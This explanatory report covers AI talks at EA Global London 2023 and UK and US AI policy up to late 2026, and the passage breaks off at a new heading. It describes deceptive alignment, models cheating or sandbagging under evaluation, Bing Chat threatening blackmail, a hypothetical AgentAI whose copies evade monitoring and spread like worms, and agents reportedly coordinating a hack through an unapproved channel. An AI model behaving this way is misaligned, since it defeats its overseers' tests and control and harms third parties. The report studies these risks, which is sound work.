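# AI governance and alignment talks at EA Global: London, May 2023

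## The conference and UK AI policy in spring 2023

EA Global: London 2023 was a conference of the effective altruism (EA) movement, held at Tobacco Dock in Wapping, east London, from 19 to 21 May 2023. The movement's members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good through donations, careers and volunteering. The movement has long funded and staffed work on the risks of artificial intelligence, alongside work on global poverty, farm animals and pandemics. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and publishes recordings of some of the talks.

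Three of the recorded sessions are about AI. Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, spoke on how unsafe AI could become catastrophic and what could prevent it. David Krueger, who led a machine learning group at Cambridge, spoke on mistakes in effective altruism's approach to AI safety. Neel Nanda spoke on understanding what happens inside AI models. Seventeen days after the conference closed, the British government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety.

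AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Examples would include a rule that companies must hold a licence before releasing a powerful model, or a treaty limiting who can buy advanced chips. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways its users or developers do not want. Garfinkel gave nearly the same definition in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, the slides for his talk. A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a chatbot that insults its users is misaligned, but usually causes little more than embarrassment. People can also deliberately use an aligned system to do harm.

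### The programme and what survives of it

The Happier Lives Institute's *EA Global* listing carries the organisers' description of the conference as an event for "people who have made helping others a core part of their lives", with talks, workshops and social activities. The conference opened with a reception on the Friday, followed by full days of sessions on Saturday and Sunday. People had to apply to attend, and the event page, *EA Global: London 2023*, gave a default ticket price of £200, with discounts. So the speakers were mostly addressing people who already knew the movement and its concerns. This matters particularly for Krueger's talk, which criticised effective altruists directly.

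The recordings cover only part of the programme. To cut costs, CEA filmed fewer talks than usual at some of its 2023 conferences, though it still recorded more than 100 over the year. It considered making cheap, rough recordings of the rest, but worried that this would take a fair amount of work and that few people would watch them.

The fullest list of London sessions is in Aaron Bergman's *EAG Talks*, a podcast feed of conference recordings. It has eleven of them, totaling about nine hours. Garfinkel's talk, which is missing from the feed, brings the list to twelve. Alexander Saeri wrote up that talk in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, using his own audio recording and photographs of the slides, and noted that a video appeared after he had published. Garfinkel briefly reviewed the write-up and judged it essentially accurate.

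| Speakers | Session |
|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | Catastrophic risks from unsafe AI |
| David Krueger | Mistakes were made? A critical look at how EA approached AI safety |
| Neel Nanda | Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability |
| Toby Ord | Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory |
| Adam Thomson | Getting traction on great power risks |
| John Gower, Patricia Lewis, Paul Ingram | Panel on nuclear risk |
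| Ryan Teo, Nils Justen | Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Michael Plant, Mark Fabian | Taking happiness seriously: Can we? Should we? |
| GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can | Charity evaluation and its future |
| Renan Araujo, Marie Buhl, Jam Kraprayoon | Workshop: how to prioritise |
| Karolina Sarek | Opening session |
| Several speakers | Lightning talks: thinking outside the EA cause area box |

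(Mechanistic interpretability, in Nanda's title, is research that tries to work out the algorithms a trained neural network has learned from its internal numbers. The Biological Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans such weapons.)

This list may well be incomplete. One link in Bergman's feed leads to the twelfth entry in a YouTube playlist, so the playlist had at least as many entries as the twelve sessions above, and may have had more. Any session that nobody filmed would be missing from both the list and the playlist. Garfinkel's is the only session here mainly about AI policy, and there are as many recordings on war and weapons as on AI, but neither fact is good evidence of what the full programme at Tobacco Dock contained.

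### What the government had done by 19 May

British AI policy in early spring 2023 was mostly about growth. On 29 March, ministers presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. It set out five principles for AI in every sector of the economy. As the law firm Macfarlanes lists them in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*, the principles are that AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable; that they should treat people fairly; that the organisations behind them should be suitably open about how the systems work and able to explain what they do; that somebody should be answerable for the results; and that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

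Much of the work of applying these fell to regulators that already existed, such as the ones for medicines, competition and nuclear safety.

The second policy was a taskforce, which the government first mentioned in March in an update to its foreign and security strategy. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced its funding on 24 April. The Foundation Model Taskforce was named after foundation models, the broadly capable systems, trained on huge amounts of data, that underlie products like ChatGPT. It was to follow the pattern of the Covid Vaccine Taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

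The £100 million was largely for getting Britain to build and use AI. The government planned to spend it on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. It cited a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI systems "the greatest capability we can develop", arguing that the public and business would trust safe systems and therefore adopt them. The announcement contains nothing about catastrophe or losing control of AI.

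The government also had few people who could have assessed such a risk. The department responsible employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) later reported that in June only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April.

By the conference weekend, a speaker who followed British policy could have known about the white paper, with its five principles, and the funded taskforce, which had no chair yet. The speakers also knew that the mood was changing. On a slide in his talk on Saturday 20 May, Garfinkel noted "increasingly mainstream concern about catastrophic safety risks", with views that ranged from dismissal to fatalism. The speakers could not have known from any public source that the government would call a summit or turn its taskforce towards safety.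 Somebody may have heard talk in private, but nothing on record suggests it. Krueger was working with the taskforce by September, but he was not a government adviser when he gave his talk in May.

### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was at the G7 summit in Hiroshima during the three days of the conference. On 24 May, three days after the conference closed, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary safety measures, possible international collaboration, and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The companies agreed to work with the taskforce.

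In the month after the announcement of 24 April, the government went from citing productivity figures to discussing threats to human existence. The conference took place during that month, but there is no evidence that it contributed to the change. The G7 meeting and the companies' own lobbying are more likely explanations.

The summit announcement came on 7 June, as Sunak prepared to meet President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. Both the announcement and the warning came after the conference. The summit would consider the risks of AI, including the most advanced "frontier" systems, and how countries could reduce them together. It did not yet have a venue or a date more specific than "this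 autumn".

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote the annual *State of AI* report, had to agree to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. The taskforce's focus had shifted since April, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus for the coming months. By then, AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models so that it could build better tests of them.

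The name caught up on 7 September, when the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The change was meant to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems, ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Hogarth's own argument was that a neutral third party had to do the testing, since "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". In its progress report of the same day the Frontier AI Taskforce claimed researchers with over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, up from three years in June. (Adding up careers is a generous way to measure a team, but the growth was real.)

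Some of the taskforce's new people and partners had links to the conference's community. Krueger was to help scope the taskforce's research programme before the summit. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined its advisory board. The taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had spoken at EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area earlier that year.

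### The Bletchley Declaration

The government chose Bletchley Park for the summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* describes the site as one of the birthplaces of computer science. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

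The most important paragraph in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The signatories attributed the substantial risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", or misalignment. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

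This is a strong description of the problem for a text that both the United States and China accepted, but the obligations are very weak. No country had to test a model, license a developer or stop anything. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ with "national circumstances". They also encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

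A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as recognising the importance of working together on testing. China is not on the list. Ministers told the UK Parliament a week later that the summit had also produced a plan for a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. South Korea agreed to host the next meeting.

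### From taskforce to institute

Also on 2 November, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth remaining as chair. The institute would test new frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the risks it would explore, from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the government described as the most unlikely but most extreme case. Britain agreed to work with a counterpart institute in the United States and with the government of Singapore.

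The institute took over only the taskforce's safety work. Finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities remained with the department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* for the trade publication Civil Service World. Those two jobs had dominated the April announcement six months earlier.

The name changed again under the next government. Peter Kyle, the Labour Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the body would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government (2025) called the change a "reset". Bias had been on the list of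 risks at the launch fifteen months earlier, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office.

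## Ben Garfinkel on how unsafe AI could become catastrophic and what could prevent it

Ben Garfinkel runs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became independent in 2021. Garfinkel's research has covered the security implications of AI, the causes of war and the difficulty of forecasting risks from technology, according to his GovAI staff profile.

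He had also spent years questioning the case for worrying about AI. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at the 2018 London conference, he argued for "measured skepticism". Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him at length on the same theme in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. His 2023 talk was modest too, given its subject. He subtitled it "Navigating the Situation We May or May Not Be In", and his slides give no probability of catastrophe.

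The slides are the best record of the talk. Alexander Saeri's write-up explains more, but a few of its claims are stronger than Garfinkel's wording supports.

### Planning for the tightrope

Garfinkel opened with two people who were badly frightened by nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century humanity would probably be extinct, back in barbarism or under a world government. Richard Feynman recalled that when he saw people building a bridge after Hiroshima, he thought they were crazy to bother. None of Russell's outcomes had happened by the end of the century.

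He then sorted possible futures by how much people's actions matter. In a "bumper" scenario, named after the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, AI turns out fine whatever anyone does. In a "waterfall" scenario (Saeri's write-up uses "shipwreck"), catastrophe is unavoidable. In a "tightrope" scenario, catastrophe is a real danger that people can avoid if they act well. Work on AI risk makes a difference only in a tightrope scenario, so Garfinkel advised people who do that work to plan mostly as if they were in one.

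Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose the bumper scenario has a probability of 60%, the waterfall 30% and the tightrope 10%, and that the risk of catastrophe on the tightrope is 50%. The total risk is then 30% from the waterfall plus 5% from the tightrope, or 35%. An action that cuts the risk on the tightrope by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 40%, brings the total down to 34%. In general:

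reduction in total risk = probability of the tightrope × reduction in risk on the tightrope

Here that is 10% of 10 percentage points, or one point. Dividing the other 90% differently between bumper and waterfall would change the total risk but not the one-point reduction. Lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by one point is a large return for most actions, even though this scenario was unlikely.

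But the probability still matters. If the tightrope has a 1% chance rather than 10%, the same action gains only a tenth of a point. Somebody choosing between two AI risk projects can ignore this, because a lower probability reduces the value of both by the same proportion. A finance ministry choosing between AI inspectors and hospitals has to consider it, because hospitals are useful in the bumper scenario too. Garfinkel qualified the claim on his slides with "all else equal" and wrote that the tightrope deserves attention even if its probability "is not very high". Saeri wrote that we should mostly assume we are on it "regardless of its probability". That is right only for people who have already decided to work on AI risk, and it doesn't help determine how many people should.

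Precautions also have downsides. If a licensing rule delays a safe AI system that would have sped up drug research, patients lose a year of better medicine without being any safer. Garfinkel set aside AI's other risks and benefits for the talk, so he doesn't weigh this harm in his argument.

The scenarios also overlap. A world with a 2% risk that people could halve looks like a bumper world, but halving the risk would still lower it by a full percentage point. A world where enormous effort cuts the risk from 95% to 90% looks like a waterfall world, but that effort lowers the risk by five points. We should care about how much people can change the risk, whatever we call the scenario. Garfinkel more or less accepted this later in the talk, when he defined the scenarios by how strong the necessary protections are. Weak protections are enough in a bumper world, while only implausibly strong ones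 would be enough in a waterfall world. But what is plausible changes with politics, so a waterfall world can become a tightrope world without any change in the technology.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel gave a separate reason for focusing on safety failures over other dangers from AI. Farming and industry changed societies permanently, but he doubted that anyone could have steered the long-run results, because groups that held back lost out to groups that didn't. He thought it completely plausible that some AI risks are like that. AI systems getting out of control seemed different to him because it would be an acute disaster rather than a gradual change driven by competition, and people might be able to prevent it permanently.

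### From bulk training to deceptive alignment

Garfinkel's account of the danger begins with how companies make general-purpose models. In the first stage, which he called "cranking the handle", developers collect huge amounts of text and other content from the internet, mostly without choosing it piece by piece, and run an automatic process in which the model learns to imitate it. According to Saeri's write-up, this stage uses 90 to 99 percent of the computing power. In the second stage, developers give the model feedback on its behaviour, for example by marking it down whenever it uses a slur. This feedback mostly changes when and whether the model uses an ability, and the ability itself may remain.

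Developers can't reliably predict which abilities a model will gain in the first stage, a problem ordinary software doesn't have. Without being programmed to, a model can learn to find security holes in software or give advice on chemical weapons from the same material that teaches it to write code and explain chemistry. Garfinkel expected this unpredictability to get worse as developers trained on more data with more computing power.

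Misalignment is the other part of the danger. A model may misbehave because it imitates bad behaviour in its training data, because developers rewarded the wrong things, or for reasons that nobody understands. Garfinkel's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". It couldn't do much of this, so the threats were comical. A model with both the ability and the tendency to cause harm would be dangerous even if nobody wanted it to.

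Deceptive alignment would make such a model hard to spot. Saeri explains that the model appears to improve in response to feedback but learns to hide the unwanted behaviour and show it elsewhere, which is easier for a system that can reason about whether anyone is watching. If one model no longer uses blackmail and another avoids it only when it detects a test, both behave perfectly in testing and get the same marks, so feedback based on those marks cannot favour the honest one. In his slides, Garfinkel attributes the worry to "speculative arguments", which suggest that alignment problems could first lessen and then become more severe and harder to detect.

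By 2025 outside evaluators were checking for something close to this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluators had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. They concluded that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, but they also caught it cheating many times. This is decent evidence against one form of deception in one model, but it depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing, which it wouldn't if the model were hiding its deception well.

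### Two limits that have weakened

Garfinkel said that two limits kept the models of 2023 fairly harmless, and he expected progress on both. The models were mostly confined to short, one-on-one chats with no memory, and they mostly produced things that a person could plausibly have produced.

The first limit has gone. Companies now sell models as agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. METR measures them by "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent would complete on half its attempts. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In METR's original measurements the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom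 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

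Most of METR's tasks are software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models were clearly below it a year earlier.

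The second limit is harder to judge. METR finds that when agents complete software tasks, they are typically several times faster than skilled humans, but that doesn't mean they can do something no person could. Newsroom America reported that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The story of AgentAI

Garfinkel illustrated the danger with a story set in 2035. A company called AICorp is testing AgentAI, a general-purpose system that carries out long-term plans and far exceeds human skill at many tasks. Internal tests suggest that AICorp has removed the system's dangerous abilities, but AgentAI still has them and is not using them. These abilities may include persuasion, mimicry, extortion, hacking, weapon design and AI research.

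AICorp runs vast numbers of copies, more than it can monitor closely, and gives them full access to the internet. The copies keep learning from what they encounter, so they become different from one another. Some are deceptively aligned from the start or become so, and begin to use their hidden abilities. By the time anybody understands the extent of the problem, some of the damage is done, and the copies are very hard to stop because they can spread like computer worms or make threats.

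In Saeri's version, AgentAI has already learned during feedback to hide its dangerous abilities in tests. In Garfinkel's slides, the tests could fail simply because nobody found the right way to bring those abilities out. Only some copies need to become deceptive, and they may do so after release. The version on the slides is easier to believe because it doesn't require AgentAI to deceive its testers. It also means that a perfect test for deception before release would not be enough, because the copies keep changing.

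AgentAI is far ahead of anything released before it, partly because cautious companies have been "holding back". Their caution has bought time, but it has also deprived everyone of practice with intermediate systems. Later in the talk, Garfinkel recommends buying time, but his story shows how that could backfire if nobody uses the time well.

Parts of the story have already happened on a smaller scale. In 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days through a shared message board that nobody had approved, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts. In their essay *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near?"), the AI critics Gebru and Bender attribute the incident to poor security and argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts the blame from a company to its product.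 They are right about the blame, since OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. But while poor security explains why an attack succeeds, it doesn't explain why the agents coordinated.

The hack resembles the middle of Garfinkel's story, in which many agents operate with too little monitoring and cause harm that nobody ordered. For the story to end in catastrophe, the agents would also have to do damage on a global scale, and people would have to be unable to stop them once they noticed. I expect most sceptics to doubt that last condition, which most of Garfinkel's proposed protections are meant to prevent.

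### Knowledge and defences

Garfinkel grouped the possible protections into better safety knowledge, better defences and better constraints. Safety knowledge includes methods of building reliably safe AI, and enough public understanding that people don't underestimate the risk. It also includes model evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or is inclined to use them. AICorp's mistake was in evaluating abilities, since it believed the dangerous ones were gone.

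Evaluators have far more to work with than in 2023. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But outsiders still depend on what companies let them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an ability on Garfinkel's list. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The motive is reasonable, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR and Anthropic researchers were also very unsure how to interpret what they saw. This falls well short of Garfinkel's standard that people can "reliably identify" dangerous systems.

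Garfinkel listed three kinds of defence against a dangerous system that is already running: countermeasures against particular abilities (such as better protection from hacking), closer monitoring, and reliable ways to shut the system down. He thought AI might help with the first two, and METR's use of an AI reviewer on GPT-5 is an early example.

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects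 the bill to the OpenAI incident. A switch of this kind would work on copies running in a company's own data centres, but it would do little about copies that had already spread to other people's computers, as happens in the AgentAI story.

### Constraints

Imposing constraints is mostly a job for governments. Garfinkel suggested they could require best practices for high-risk systems, perhaps through licences like those for drugs, planes and nuclear reactors. They could also issue emergency orders against developing or using a system, limit access to resources such as advanced chips, and press one another to keep to shared rules.

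By December 2026 three bills before the US Congress covered much of this list. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
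| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to Garfinkel's licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act goes beyond anything on his slides, since it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would be about 23 times as long by then. None of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

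Britain's approach was much lighter at first. Its testers relied on companies' promises to give them early access to models. An evaluator in that position can find a danger and warn people, but it needs someone else to stop the release.

Limits on chips are already in force, but some chips still get past them. At hearings in early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about Nvidia chips being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. The Bletchley Declaration created no binding international rules.

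### Compressing the risk curve

Garfinkel did not claim to know how much protection is enough, but he pointed out that protections can partly substitute for one another. For example, if evaluators could reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones, governments could leave most developers alone. Without good evaluations, governments may need much blunter rules to get the same safety.

He pictured the risk over time as a curve that rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as protections catch up. The aim is to "compress" the curve by lowering its peak and bringing the risk down sooner. For example, a 1% risk of catastrophe every year for ten years adds up to about 9.6%. Halving the yearly risk cuts the total to about 4.9%, and so does ending the risk after five years. Doing both cuts it to about 2.5%.

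This is why Garfinkel saw value in measures that could not eliminate the risk, such as moderately reliable evaluations, strict liability or unenforced safety standards. Weak measures can also lead to stronger ones. Saeri's write-up gives the example of publishing how well companies follow voluntary standards, and a government could later turn those standards into law. One reader commented on Saeri's post that the approaches sounded "too timid to be effective". That is a reasonable worry about the voluntary measures, but it seems unfair to licensing and emergency orders.

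Garfinkel's list included voluntary moratoriums, which have proved difficult to sustain. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a statement that November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. At the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Garfinkel had separately listed lower competitive pressure as a way to reduce risk. That pressure makes moratoriums harder because a company that pauses alone may let a rival take the lead. Shared limits would ease this problem, but only if rivals agree to them and someone can verify that they comply.

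## David Krueger on mistakes in effective altruism's approach to AI safety

The competitive pressure that makes pauses hard to sustain is also central to David Krueger's view of AI risk. In May 2023 he was an assistant professor at Cambridge, where his research group worked on aligning deep learning systems. According to *David Krueger*, a profile from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he aimed to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, governance and advocacy.

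His London session, "Mistakes were made? A critical look at how EA approached AI safety", lasted 56 minutes, and Bergman's feed has the recording without a description. There appears to be no public transcript, slides or attendee's notes, and it isn't clear from the title alone which mistakes he discussed. But Krueger explained his views on AI safety many times before and after the conference.

### Two communities that didn't understand each other

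Krueger began thinking about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) in about 2009. At first he didn't expect advanced AI in his lifetime. An online course by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind in 2012, he recalled on the panel *Current Issues in AI Safety* (July 2024). He started graduate study the next year, curious to hear why experts weren't worried about AI escaping human control. He thought there was about an even chance that they had good reasons. They told him they had never thought about it and that it seemed silly.

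AI researchers' attitudes to the risk of extinction changed slowly. In *Facing ai extinction*, a New Scientist comment from a month before the conference, Krueger (2023) was still asking why so many of them dismissed the danger. He later told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had written off AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

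In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview that Michaël Trazzi published in January 2023, Krueger said that machine learning researchers and people worried about extinction each failed to appreciate the other's perspective. This mattered to him because he expected alignment methods to keep improving without ever becoming reliable enough to stake humanity's survival on. People would therefore have to agree not to build or release some systems, and he didn't think those already convinced of the risk could bring that about alone.

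In March 2023, he posted "Publish or Perish" on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, urging them to make their work legible to academics. According to Transformer, he had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

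The last excuse has some merit. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. But researchers can write a paper that academics would understand and post it online the same day, so the need for speed is a much better reason for not waiting for reviewers than for writing only for friends.

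### Safety as a common good

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk in December, Krueger (2023) argued that AI safety is "not purely a technical problem". One reason is that safety requires sacrifices, such as speed. Keeping a person in charge of an AI system's decisions means waiting for that person, and an organisation may take weeks to discuss a result that a machine could act on in milliseconds.

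Another reason is that safety from extinction is a common good. Everybody benefits from it, including people who contributed nothing, so developers have too little incentive to provide it.

An invented example shows the problem. Companies A and B are about to launch rival AI systems in a market worth $10 billion. Thorough safety testing costs $1 billion and delays the launch. If they launch together they split the market evenly, but a company that launches first takes $8 billion of it and leaves $2 billion for the other. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

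| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| A skips testing | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns $4 billion more by skipping the tests, and B is in the same position. If each untested system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and both companies skip testing, the total risk is about 2%. This barely changes their calculations, since a 2% chance of losing $5 billion costs each company $100 million on average, far less than the tests cost. The owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but eight billion other people have the same reason and don't get the money.

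Competition is only part of the problem. A monopoly would also make more by skipping the tests, because it would save $1 billion and risk only 1% of its $10 billion. The two companies wouldn't want an agreement to test either, since both make more money when neither does. Someone outside has to change the companies' incentives, for instance by requiring a licence. Making companies pay for damage afterwards could discourage smaller accidents, but it wouldn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

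Companies have some selfish reasons to be careful, since a visible accident can ruin a product. These reasons are strongest for frequent, small failures and weakest for the case Krueger worries about, a rare disaster without warning signs.

Krueger's example was a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and had a one in a million chance of killing everybody. He said that if such systems exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". This is wrong on his numbers, because a thousand launches would carry only about a 0.1% chance of extinction. Each launch would still kill 8,000 people on average, which is a terrible trade for a billion dollars. His conclusion would follow if developers also accepted much larger risks. If each launch had a one in a hundred chance of killing everybody, 69 launches would make extinction more likely than not.

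### Why alignment would not be enough

Krueger uses the "ditch of danger" to explain why partial progress on alignment could make things worse. Nobody wants to release a badly misaligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the incentive to release it grows long before anyone can trust it. The danger falls again only if alignment becomes very good.

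Even then he saw problems. If AI systems faithfully served their users, he said, the result might be roughly like everybody waking up a thousand times smarter. Many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and institutions that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If the systems served their developers instead, it would be more like Sam Altman alone waking up a million times smarter, and power would be extremely concentrated.

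On the July 2024 panel, he estimated the risk of extinction from AI, or something equally bad, at 70 or 80%, and thought that perfect alignment would cut it roughly in half. He had become more optimistic about the technical side but more worried about a gradual loss of control, in which competition pushes people to hand more decisions to machines. He disliked sorting disasters into accidents and deliberate misuse because he expected most of the risk to come from cases in between, such as a chief executive who knows that a system is risky but releases it because the business will fail otherwise.

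Krueger's estimates are guesses, but they make a stronger case for technical research than he usually does. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he wrote that such research is "unlikely to play a decisive" role. Yet by his estimates, perfect alignment would reduce extinction risk by 35 to 40 percentage points, and it's hard to think of a law that would do as much. His argument for putting governance first depends on his belief that nobody will get close to perfect alignment.

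Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave the panel an example of the attitude Krueger opposes. When Trager visited AI researchers at Oxford in 2019, people told him that alignment needed a technical solution because nobody had a solution to world peace. He thought this made no sense, since social and technical solutions often have to work together.

### The extinction statement and the taskforce

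Krueger soon had a chance to see whether more people would come on board. On 30 May 2023, nine days after the conference closed, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leaders from Meta had signed.

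Krueger is a listed signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, though the press release doesn't mention him. According to CNN (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, said Krueger first proposed the statement. Krueger also says he initiated it. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Krueger helped push for the statement and that people used to mock him for his concerns.

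The statement showed that eminent scientists would sign a blunt warning about extinction. Hendrycks said many of them had been discussing the issue only in private. The statement was also easy to sign because it proposed no remedy, unlike a call earlier that year for a six-month pause, which leaders at OpenAI and Google had rejected.

Krueger worked only briefly with the government's taskforce. In *AI Safety Institute*, a February progress report, Hogarth (2024) thanked him for "a brilliant six months" helping to set up the organisation and said Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger* calls him a former research director there, but the taskforce's first and third progress reports give that title only to other people.

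### Complaints that pull in opposite directions

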